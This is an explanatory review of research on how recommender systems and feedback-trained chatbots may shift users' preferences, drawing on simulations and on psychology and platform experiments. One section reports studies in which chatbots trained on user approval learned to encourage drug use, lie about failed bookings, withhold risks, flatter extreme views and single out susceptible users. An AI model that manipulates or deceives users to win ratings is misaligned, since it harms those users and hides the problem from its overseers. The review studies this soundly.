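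The penalty discourages a recommender from moving users far from their initial or natural preferences. It adds two terms to the reward, so the system scores well only if the user's picks would also have suited both sets of preferences. With all three terms weighted equally, the reinforcement-learning system's score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it is 30%, and a company would get less engagement from this complicated system than from the plain myopic recommender, which scored 5.71.

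The improvement in the other two scores is expected, since the researchers trained the system on them. It shows that the training works, but not whether users are better off. A random feed is also a debatable standard. By that standard, a user who comes to love chess through a good recommendation, but would never have found it in a random feed, has moved away from their natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

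Applying the penalty to real people would also require estimating their preferences, which can't be observed directly. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated ten-step histories to estimate a user's next preference from what the user had seen and picked so far. The choice model turned each estimate into a predicted pick, and training adjusted the network so that its predicted picks matched the actual ones more closely. The trained network could then predict how preferences would change under a recommender that the company had not yet released.

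The estimation method worked nearly as well as one given the true rules, but it overestimated the manipulative system's score by initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized system well above the unpenalized one. The method also needs a roughly correct model of how people choose, and its estimates got worse when that model was badly wrong.

### What the simulations can establish

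Both groups simulated users whom a recommender could change to increase long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to change users, and they warn that not every real setting will have that property. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. Neither simulation is therefore evidence that real people can be changed in this way, or that changing them would increase engagement.

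In their defence, the studies were meant to test whether a learner discovers such a strategy when one exists, and they show that one can. Nobody programmed the provoking recommender to work in three phases. It found them using only counts of posts and clicks. Freitas-Groff had doubted that a system could detect the small benefit of a changed user amid the noise of individual clicks, but in this simulation one did.

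The algorithm in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had an easy task, though, with three possible recommendations and five types of user. They chose the simple form of Q-learning over the neural-network version because it provably converges on the best policy. They had written a rule that made provocation the best policy, so the algorithm was guaranteed to find it with enough training. The companies' systems are approximate and have no such guarantee. Carroll and colleagues used a neural network, which is more realistic, but it chose from only six mixes of content.

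Simulations that make different assumptions about users can lead to the opposite conclusion. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a simulator in which people get bored with uniform content and end the session early, so a system that plans ahead is rewarded for varying what it shows. *RecoMind* (2025) argues that optimizing for the short term can make content repetitive, and presents reinforcement learning as a remedy. It simulates users with a company's existing prediction models, so a recommender trained on them can exploit a change in preferences only if those models reproduce it.

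Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and their simulation represents all of them by click probabilities. If a left-wing user's click probability rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the user may have adopted stronger views or may just be temporarily angry. The recommender gets the same clicks either way, but only adopting stronger views would be the lasting change in what people want that Russell describes.

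### Chatbots that learn to win approval

A language model can simulate a user and respond to anything a system writes, so researchers no longer have to list the system's possible strategies in advance. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from such simulated users, who gave a positive or negative rating after each conversation. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

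They tested four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour emerged in each within a few rounds:

- When users described a temptation, such as drug use, and wanted support for giving in to it, the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
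- When users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.

In the first experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about temptation with a mix of users, only some of whom would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At first the background described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

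This is how the researchers answer the objection that their simulated users are unrealistic. It doesn't matter much that most people don't reward manipulation if a system can find the few who do. An average over all users would also hide the problem. Many of the trained chatbots showed almost no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed none.

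One attempted remedy, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, did little in the conversations about temptation, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

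Most of these results don't closely match Russell's claim, because a user who already wants encouragement, or who believes a lie about a booking, hasn't acquired a new preference. The third case is the closest parallel. If a user went ahead with the harmful activity, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their rating of the chatbot's next reply. Encouragement therefore increased the reward one step later, just as showing topic B early did. The chatbot greatly increased the share of users who went ahead, but Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and it changed only a decision and perhaps some beliefs about the risks.

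Their conversations also lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the chatbots became no more harmful. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. So the experiments show that a system can learn to manipulate its users without planning far ahead, but they don't confirm that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

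### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. Each simulated person chose between two messages, and the models were trained on the winners. Success and dishonesty usually rose together. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model, Qwen. It fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, Llama, even though Llama's posts won more often after training.

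El and Zou also tested some of the pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So training on simulated people can make a system more persuasive to real ones. But the audience's tastes stayed fixed throughout, so the models could adapt their writing to those tastes but had no opportunity to change them.

Some evidence now supports the assumption that real users reward replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that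 users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes the susceptible minority in the experiments by Williams and colleagues more plausible, though high ratings don't show that anyone trained the chatbot to seek them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained chatbots on feedback from real users. The reward included a prediction of whether a user would respond to a message with a heart, which users do for only about 1 message in 1,000. In a live experiment, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. People often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so messages with "bye"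 in the training data were twice as likely to have one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company developed explicitly to increase engagement. Meta released eight of them to the public, and seven increased engagement in week-long tests. The exception, version 12, reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%, even though a model that predicted which replies people would find engaging rated it above its predecessor 71% of the time, well above the usual range. The team then limited how strongly it optimizes for such predictions. It also decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

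These failures came from errors in predicting users' responses, which the recommender simulations leave out. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their system on the simulated users' actual responses, so once it had found what each user liked, it could get more clicks only by changing the user. Meta trained its chatbots on a prediction of how people would respond, and exploiting errors in that prediction was easier than changing anybody. Version 12 scored well on the predicted responses, but real users engaged less. Because such errors reduce engagement, the company has a commercial reason to find and fix them, but it has no such reason to fix a strategy that raises engagement by changing users.

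## Can feedback loops narrow tastes without any such incentive?

The two-visit example showed that a myopic recommender can change its users by accident. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) cites this as a reason not to rely on myopia for safety. The systems in this section do not plan ahead, and most of them treat each user's tastes as fixed. Whether they narrow those tastes depends mostly on how people respond to repetition.

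### Clicks, skips and a runaway interest

Take one user and one topic, and let the user's interest be the probability of clicking on an item about that topic. Interest starts at 0.55. Each click adds 0.02 and each skip subtracts 0.02, within the limits of 0 and 1. At interest p, the average change per showing is:

0.02p − 0.02(1 − p) = 0.04(p − 0.5)

So the distance from 0.5 grows by 4% per showing on average. It starts at 0.05 and has to grow tenfold, to 0.5, before the user clicks every time. That takes about 59 showings, because 1.04⁵⁹ is about 10. If a user starts at 0.45 instead, their interest falls to zero in the same time.

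Individual users don't all follow the average. A few early skips can lower someone's interest from 0.55 to below 0.5, where further skips become more likely than clicks. With these numbers, about a quarter of the users who start at 0.55 end up with no interest.

This does not depend on what the recommender is designed to achieve. A recommender that chose topics by tossing a coin would show the topic half the time, so the distance would grow by 2% per round, and certainty would take about 116 rounds instead of 59.

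Varied recommendations don't necessarily keep tastes broad either. Suppose a user's interest in football starts at 0.55 and their interest in chess at 0.45. A myopic system shows only football, so interest in football climbs to 1. Interest in chess stays at 0.45, because in this model it changes only when the user sees chess. A feed that alternates between the two takes twice as long to raise interest in football to 1, but it also reduces interest in chess to zero.

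With the myopic system, the click rate rises from 55% to 100%. The user's tastes have changed and become easier to satisfy, but only as a by-product. So if a platform's long-standing users click more and more on the same topics, that doesn't prove its software had an incentive to change them.

### How people respond to repetition

The example is a special case of a model by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a study from the AI company DeepMind. In its simplest version, each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

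new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

In the example, k is 0.04 and b is −0.02. Interest runs away whenever k is positive and settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. If clicks made the user slightly tired of the topic and skips made them slightly keener, with the same step of 0.02, k would be −0.04 and interest would return to 0.5 from either side. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own response determines whether interest runs away, while the recommender can only speed this up or slow it down.

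They also prove two results for users who respond partly at random. The weaker one requires only some chance that interest will rise when it is high and fall when it is low. It applies even to a user who nearly always drifts back to where they started, because a long enough run of random moves in the same direction will eventually take interest past any level. The stronger result describes a lasting change and requires interest to move outwards on average at both extremes.

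Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that this model treats items as unrelated. Real recommenders use a click on one item to predict clicks on similar ones. Kalimeris and colleagues therefore model matrix factorization, a standard method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results to get a score, and converts that score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item.

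They mainly assume that somebody who leans towards an item is a little more likely to like it than the system predicts, and that somebody who leans against it is a little less likely to. For a user of moderate sensitivity and an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. Training on the user's likes raises the score, but the true chance rises too, so the prediction stays too low. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's estimates could stop changing only for a user with no leanings, and that any leaning, however slight, grows. In their simulations, the items split into those the user almost always likes and those the user almost never likes.

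The assumption nearly guarantees the result, because it ties the user's true tastes to the system's latest estimate. If the user's tastes were fixed but stronger than the system first estimated, the scores would rise for a while and then level off.

The same researchers ran a test on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos over a week contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of the videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This fits a feedback loop better than an incentive, since the recommender had apparently been showing so many of these videos that it reduced engagement. But the test measured only exposure and engagement, so it cannot show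 whether anyone's taste for the videos had changed.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent preferences and items as directions, as Carroll and colleagues did. A user's liking for an item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between the preference p and the item q, both drawn as arrows of length 1. Seeing the item changes the preference as follows:

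new p ∝ p + η (p · q) q

Here η is the user's sensitivity, and ∝ means the new arrow is rescaled to length 1. The preference moves towards items the user likes and away from items they dislike. If the system repeats one item, the tangent of the angle between user and item is divided by 1 + η each time. With η at 0.1, a user who starts 60° from the item is 34° away after ten showings and 14° away after twenty. Their liking for it rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and then to 0.97.

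This makes high engagement almost trivial to achieve, because the system only has to find something the user likes at all and keep showing it. However long it runs, its total engagement falls short of what perfect recommendations at every step would achieve by no more than a fixed amount. Planning further ahead could gain no more than that amount, so the incentive Russell describes would be weak here even though the users change a great deal. When there are fewer items than users, people who started with slightly different tastes converge on the nearest item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

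### When familiarity turns into boredom

Each of these results depends on people liking something more as they consume more of it. But liking can also fade with repetition, as when someone hears a favourite song too often. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, describes a model he published in 2026 in which enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls. He gives the example of hip-hop, which many listeners liked only after repeated exposure. Knight argues that a recommender in 1978 would have suggested it to fans of disco and funk, received few clicks and stopped suggesting it.

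Interest can't grow without limit in this model, because boredom brings it back down. Knight gives two reasons the feed can still narrow. The first is myopia. A platform that judges a recommendation over a few weeks won't see a benefit that takes years to appear, even if it understands how familiarity works. The second is that a platform may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality, without recognizing that its own past recommendations made a song familiar or stale. Such a platform eventually stops exploring altogether.

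*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trap in the model called straddling. Suppose a listener rates a favourite song 8 out of 10 when it is fresh but 3 when it is overplayed, and rates a mediocre song 3. The system alternates between the two songs, and they appear equally good in its data. The favourite's rating would return to 8 after a long enough break, but the system never leaves it unplayed for that long.

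The listener becomes more predictable but harder to satisfy, and the platform's forecasts can be extremely accurate throughout because they correctly predict the boredom that its recommendations cause.

Knight tested the model with mathematical proofs and 1,000 simulated trials, and used no data on real listeners. The shape of the curve is therefore an assumption, like the reinforcing effect of clicks in the other models. Both could be right, since the same person may respond as Jiang and colleagues suppose in the first few weeks of a new interest and as Knight supposes two years later. The exposure experiments in a later section bear on which response is more common.

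### Narrower choices with unchanged tastes

A feedback loop can also narrow what people choose while their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users whose tastes differ and never change. At each step, ten new items appear, and every user picks one item they haven't yet consumed.

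Users in this simulation know their own tastes well, but they favour items that the software ranks near the top of the list. A user picks the item with the highest product of known enjoyment and a position weight, which is n^−0.8 for the nth position. The item in tenth place has a weight of 0.16, so it has to be about six times as enjoyable as the item in first place before the user picks it.

A user's choices reflect both their preferences and what the system recommended, but the system learns from those choices as if they reflected preference alone. This problem is called confounding. Suppose the system has ranked thrillers at the top for a user who prefers comedies. The user watches some thrillers, the system infers that the user likes them, and the next list contains more.

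Chaney and colleagues measured homogenization, the tendency of different people's consumption to become more alike, by pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them in common, score 5/15, or a third. People with similar tastes should share some films, so the baseline was the overlap the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations.

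When the researchers trained each system only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step on all the data so far, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every system they tested except random recommendations, and also when they paired users at random. Ranking items by popularity made users the most alike. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be the most homogenized, which suggests that the system was steering people with unusual tastes towards choices that did not suit them.

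Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, show the same error with two simulated film viewers. A system trained on ratings of its own recommendations wrongly infers that the viewers have the same tastes, while one that recommends at random does not. They propose estimating how a recommendation affects a rating, instead of treating ratings as direct evidence of taste.

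Users in these simulations have the same preferences at the end as at the start, so a better list would undo the damage at once. In the platform's records, though, the process would look very much like a change in taste. The outcome also depends on how heavily people rely on the ranking. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), simulated users choose from the recommended items according to their own preferences, and the recommender can then make niche or extreme content less prominent than it would otherwise be.

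### Exploration and fresh content

If people do respond to clicks with growing interest, a platform can still change how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100. Each item had its own step size between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click raised interest in about half the items and lowered it in the rest. They compared five recommenders:

- one that chose at random;
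- two standard learning methods, of which one always tried unseen items first and the other explored less;
- one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five;
- one that knew the step sizes and showed the five items with the largest.

Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's top interests to the five most reinforcing items. The random one also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. The recommender that knew the user's current interests changed them faster than either learning method did, so accuracy sped up the change even without planning.

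The last recommender, which Jiang and colleagues designed to maximize long-run engagement, changed users' interests fastest by far. But it selected items only by the size of each change, so it kept showing items in which the user was losing interest. A system that really maximized clicks would have dropped them. The comparison is therefore a better measure of how fast interests change than of how much an incentive adds to an accidental loop.

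A little noise in the accurate recommender's scores made interests run away faster, because the system found items more reinforcing than its first five, but larger amounts slowed the process. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) studies a learning method that wrongly assumes fixed tastes, applied to users who drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the method still learns what users like, but the more it relies on what it has already learned, the more it can polarize them. In Knight's model, moderate errors help because they interrupt overplayed favourites and introduce unfamiliar styles. Too many errors leave the listener worse off, because the system loses useful information.

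A growing supply of new items worked better. If each item appears only a limited number of times, interest in it can't run away. Jiang and colleagues let the pool grow over 10,000 steps. The method that tries unseen items first needed about 600 items by the end to stop the runaway almost completely, while the method that explores less needed about 50,000. With the two recommenders that had perfect knowledge, interest ran away at every growth rate they tested.

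This remedy assumes that people are interested in single items. A platform gets new football clips every minute, but if each one feeds a general interest in football, the supply of *topics* hardly grows and the remedy fails. The source of the new items also matters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses AI models that are repeatedly retrained on whichever of their own outputs people pick. When the model's output and people's preferences both start with a strong enough bias towards one item, the output converges on that item. Giving people more outputs to pick from speeds this up, because selection becomes stricter and competing items disappear sooner.

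Dean and Morgenstern use randomness to keep a user's preference where it started. A mixture of items can do this if their pulls on the preference cancel out. For example, if one item lies 30° to the left of the user's preference and another 30° to the right, showing each half the time keeps the preference in the middle on average. Always showing the closest available item doesn't work, because the user drifts towards it.

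If the two items are 60° away on either side, the balance is unstable. A small drift to the left makes the user like the left-hand item more and the right-hand item less, so the next few showings increase the drift. With two symmetrically placed items, the method works only if they are within 45° of the user. For larger sets of items, Dean and Morgenstern's general condition is that the starting preference must be the direction in which the mixture pulls most strongly, which is the dominant eigenvector of the items' weighted average of qqᵀ. Their guarantee also assumes that users become less sensitive over time, and that the system knows the starting preference or can infer it from responses that its own recommendations are already altering.

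Keeping a user's tastes from shifting reduces engagement. In the example with items at 30°, the user's liking for each recommendation stays at 0.87, while repeating either item would raise it towards 1. A company using this method would give up about 13% of the engagement it could eventually get, so it has no commercial reason to adopt the method if people really respond this way.

### Users who push back

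The users in all these models take whatever comes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who notice that their opinions are drifting and cut down on clicking. An opinion x runs from −1, fully against something, to 1, fully in favour. The user starts at x₀ and receives recommendations with the position u:

after a click: new x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

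after a skip: new x = (αx₀ + βx) / (α + β)

The constants α and β set the weights of the user's original and current opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use 0.25 and 0.2 in their main simulations. A user who starts at −1, always receives recommendations at 1 and always clicks ends up at about 0.38. The user changes sides but doesn't reach the extreme, because every update includes a pull back towards the original opinion. If α were 0, the user would end up at 1. The model includes this pull even when users don't resist recommendations, whereas the runaway models lack it.

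A user who clicks less and less drifts all the way back to an opinion of −1, but gives up the platform's content. A more flexible user clicks less only when their opinion has moved too far, say by more than 0.1, and can keep some of the enjoyment. Suppose a user cares equally about enjoying content and keeping their opinion, and each click is worth 1. In the long run, always clicking is worth −0.19 per step to this user, quitting is worth 0, and the flexible policy is worth at least 0 and can be worth more. For a user who cares much more about the content than about the drift, no policy is better than always clicking.

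Mollabagher and Naghizadeh chose constants that make the effects easy to see, so the example overstates both the drift and how well resistance reverses it. A single click moves the user from −1 to 0.10, and one skip afterwards brings them back to −0.51. Resistance also requires that people notice the drift and still want their old opinion back. That may describe someone who worries about becoming angrier online, but it is a poor description of someone who has come to love chess and has no wish to go back.

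A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), adds friends who influence one another and makes clicking probabilistic. Each time a user's opinion is too far from where it began, the user cuts their chance of clicking by a fixed factor. If both the recommendations and the friends' opinions stay far enough from the user's original view, the chance of a click falls to zero. The recommendations can still reach this user through friends who keep clicking.

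In the mathematical results of both papers, the platform keeps recommending the same thing as clicks dwindle. A real platform would change its recommendations, and a system that planned ahead would have a reason to keep the drift within what such users tolerate.

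## Do people come to like what they are shown?

Simulated users come to like football more or tire of a song because a researcher programmed them to. Psychologists have measured how real people respond to repetition, mostly in experiments that last minutes. A few researchers have also tested how people respond to recommendations.

### Familiarity and boredom

People tend to like something more the more often they encounter it, even if the encounters bring them no benefit. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect and trace it to a 1968 paper by Robert Zajonc. One of Zajonc's examples was a student who attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. In 1989 Robert Bornstein reviewed about 200 studies of the effect.

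Many of those studies used meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them, so that nobody would have feelings about it beforehand. Judging such material is very different from choosing a film. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments that are closer to that kind of choice. In one, Hekkert and colleagues repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra showing raised ratings of how attractive a product's proportions were by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Other researchers got similar results with banner advertisements and pictures of fashion designs.

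Liking can also fall with repetition. Nelson and Meyvis played songs to people and asked how happy they were with them. Average happiness fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into a song. In another experiment, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for this return towards a baseline.

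These experiments measure how much people enjoy something at the moment, not their taste for it. The loss of 15 points of liking with each minute of a song must be temporary, or nobody would have a favourite song. Gains from familiarity may be just as temporary, but an experiment that ends with the last showing can't measure whether they last.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, report that researchers now generally agree that familiarity shapes musical preferences. But experiments have both supported and contradicted the best-known theory of how it does so, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Knight's model, in which enjoyment rises and then falls, is consistent with this disputed theory.

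### Turning an effect into a testable model

Curmei and colleagues want models of changing preferences to start from effects like these. They represent a user's preference and an item as lists of numbers, p and v, and calculate the rating from them as in matrix factorization. They then write each effect as a rule for how p changes:

mere exposure: new p = p + γ(v − p)

hedonic adaptation: new p = p + γ(b − p)

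Here b is the user's baseline preference, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the preference moves toward the item shown. If γ is 0.1, each showing closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the user's preference and the item, so seven showings close about half of the original gap.

Under the mere-exposure rule, users move towards whatever they see, even things they dislike, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model, seeing a disliked item pushes them further away from it. This difference affects whether a varied feed keeps tastes broad. In the earlier example of clicks and skips, alternating football with chess drove interest in chess to zero. Under mere exposure, the same feed would leave the user about halfway between the two.

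A third rule comes from operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments change behaviour. The simulated user expects roughly the average of their recent ratings, and their preferences move towards items that beat this expectation and away from items that fall short. If the recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's interest swings up and down. A good item makes the user keener, so they rate it higher each time, until their expectations catch up. Then a slightly disappointing showing lowers their interest, and the next showing disappoints them more because their expectations fall more slowly than their ratings. The user ends up bored with everything until their expectations are low enough for another item to exceed them.

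The two rules therefore make different predictions that a platform could check. Mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while conditioning predicts swings. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, which may mean their version of the conditioning rule is wrong. They did not test any of the rules on platform data, but they use the approach to criticize earlier models. For example, they consider it implausible that interest can grow without limit, as it does in the model by Jiang and colleagues. They also object that Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommender systems.

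The rules also differ in what happens after exposure stops. Suppose mere exposure and adaptation both operate at the speeds Curmei and colleagues use in their simulations, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. If a user constantly sees the same item, their preferences settle 91% of the way from their baseline to that item. If the item then disappears, their preferences drift back, losing half of the change after 69 steps. Under mere exposure alone, their preferences would stay where they were. To find out which account is closer to the truth, researchers have to measure people's tastes again some time after the last showing.

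### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Some recommender systems display a predicted rating next to each item. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues tested whether these predictions affect people's own ratings by asking people to re-rate films. The new ratings were mostly consistent with the old ones when no prediction was shown, but when one was shown, they shifted towards it, whether or not it was accurate. People could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

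Those people were rating films from memory, so the prediction may have swayed them only because they remembered the films poorly. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tried to rule this out with three laboratory experiments, published in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, and their ratings still shifted towards the predictions they were shown. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen.

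In related experiments with jokes, researchers raised some displayed predictions by one star, lowered others by one star and left the rest unchanged. They then subtracted the original prediction from each person's rating. For example, if the system predicted three stars but displayed four, and a reader rated the joke 3.4, the difference was 0.4. Because the researchers chose at random which predictions to alter, any systematic gap in these differences between the raised and lowered groups must come from the display.

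Seeing a predicted rating could change the rating people give a joke without changing how much they enjoy it. A reader who isn't sure whether a mildly funny joke deserves three stars or four may choose the number shown. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* by changing the format of the predictions. Graphical predictions influenced ratings less than numerical ones did, but no format removed the influence completely. The match between the prediction and rating scales explained only some of the effect.

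Displayed ratings also affect what people will pay. In an experiment that the University of Minnesota's Carlson School describes, each extra star in the recommendation for a song raised people's willingness to pay for it by 10 to 15%. Because they answered in money and not stars, they were doing more than copying the rating they saw. But they may have treated the stars as evidence that the song was good, which would be a change in belief rather than in liking. If their liking had changed, the difference should remain after the rating is removed, for instance in which songs they choose to play a month later.

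Anchoring can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In the joke example, the system displayed four stars to someone who would otherwise have given three, an error of one star. Seeing the four stars raised the person's rating to 3.4, which reduced the error to 0.6. The user became easier to predict, perhaps without any change in taste, and the system then uses the altered rating to train its next predictions.

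### Information that looks like taste

MovieLens is a non-commercial site, running since 1997, that recommends films but doesn't show them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) used it to separate two things a recommendation does, which are making people aware of a film and telling them they would probably like it.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. They assigned the films in each set at random:

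- one went to a control group, which the site neither recommended nor asked about;
- one went to an exposure-only group, which appeared in surveys but not in recommendations;
- one went to a recommendation group, which could appear both in surveys and among the eight "top picks" on the home page.

When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, they predicted the rating they would give it and said how certain they were. The survey made users aware of the films without presenting them as recommendations. The main analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months.

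Over the study, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3% of the recommended films. Reminding people that a film exists had little effect, while recommending it more than doubled viewing. These figures cover only sets in which at least one film had appeared in a survey or a recommendation, and they use the stricter of two measures of viewing. On the looser measure, which counts any new rating on the site, awareness accounts for nearly half of the total effect. That share is probably too high, because the surveys also prompted people to rate films they had seen long before.

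A recommendation also makes a film more prominent than a survey does. Users could click on a recommended film to see its trailer, cast and synopsis, but could not do so from the survey. Recommending a film raised the share of users who visited its details page by about 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while the survey had no effect on visits. Some of the effect that Aridor and colleagues attribute to information may therefore come from convenience, or from users repeatedly seeing the film on the home page.

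On average, a recommendation changed neither how certain survey respondents were nor the distance between their expected rating and the site's prediction. It made a difference only to people who had been unsure, and it moved the most uncertain users' expected ratings about a twentieth of a star closer to the prediction. This probably understates the effect, because anyone who was persuaded to watch the film dropped out of the comparison. Still, the changes are so small that new expectations may not explain most of the extra viewing. A later version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), concludes that information matters more than awareness, particularly for less experienced viewers.

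Two differences between the studies may explain why Aridor and colleagues found no average effect while Cosley's experiment did find one. Aridor and colleagues point out that their users were rating films they had not seen, while Cosley's users had seen theirs. Also, in the Aridor study the home page displayed the site's prediction but the later survey did not, and a displayed number may influence ratings less once it is out of view.

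Like the football fan who learned that chess can be fast, people can change their choices without changing their taste when they become more certain of what they will enjoy. Suppose a woman has never seen a Korean thriller and thinks her rating of one is equally likely to be two stars or five. Her expected rating is 3.5, but she dislikes risk, so she picks a comedy that she is sure deserves 3.5. Then she tries a recommended thriller and gives it five stars. She now expects to enjoy similar films and watches a dozen of them over the next few months. From the site's records, she seems to have developed a taste for thrillers, but she would have made the same choices at the start if she had known how much she would like them.

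The MovieLens data fit this explanation. Users were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. Among the exposure-only films, going from least to most certain was associated with an increase of about three percentage points in the chance of watching, compared with about one point for an extra star of expected enjoyment. Watching a film also made people more certain about similar films, so one successful recommendation can affect many later choices. Merely getting a recommendation did not make people more certain about similar films.

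Someone who watches a dozen thrillers may also come to enjoy slow plots that once bored them. To detect this change, researchers would need to ask people to rate the same films again, or compare their enjoyment of new thrillers with that of similar viewers who have seen none. Aridor and colleagues measured what people expected and what they watched, which shows that information matters but doesn't rule out a change in taste.

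### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues measured attitudes directly, including a month after the exposure ended. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the participants only answered a questionnaire and carried on listening as usual. For the next four, they listened to a three-minute mix every weekday. One group heard a different electronic genre each day, and the other heard only trance, a fast and energetic style. The last four weeks had no sessions, and the participants then answered the questionnaire again.

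The experiment's twenty mixes, at three minutes each, added one hour of music over four weeks. That is about a normal day's listening for the participants whose listening data the researchers could collect.

People answered whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music at each of five frequencies, from once a month to every day, and their score was the number of times they said yes. Openness rose slightly by the end of the sessions, but only at the edge of statistical significance, and a month later it was not significantly above the starting level. The median score was 4 out of 5 at every stage. Most people had started near the top of the scale, so their scores had little room to rise.

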